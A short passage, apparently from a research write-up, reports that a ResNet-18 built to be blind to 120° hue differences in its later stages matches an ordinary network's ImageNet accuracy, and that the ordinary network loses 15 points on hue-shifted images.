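After the one-stage ImageNet network combines the hue copies, its later layers can't distinguish pure red from pure green or blue, which are 120° apart in hue, though they can still distinguish red from yellow. It was as accurate as the ordinary network on the original images, so a ResNet-18 can learn to classify ImageNet photographs without distinguishing those hues in its last three stages.

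The ordinary ResNet-18 lost 15 points on the hue-shifted images, so its answers did depend on hue. The redesigned network was trained from scratch under a different constraint and may have learned to rely more on shape, texture or the remaining differences in colour.
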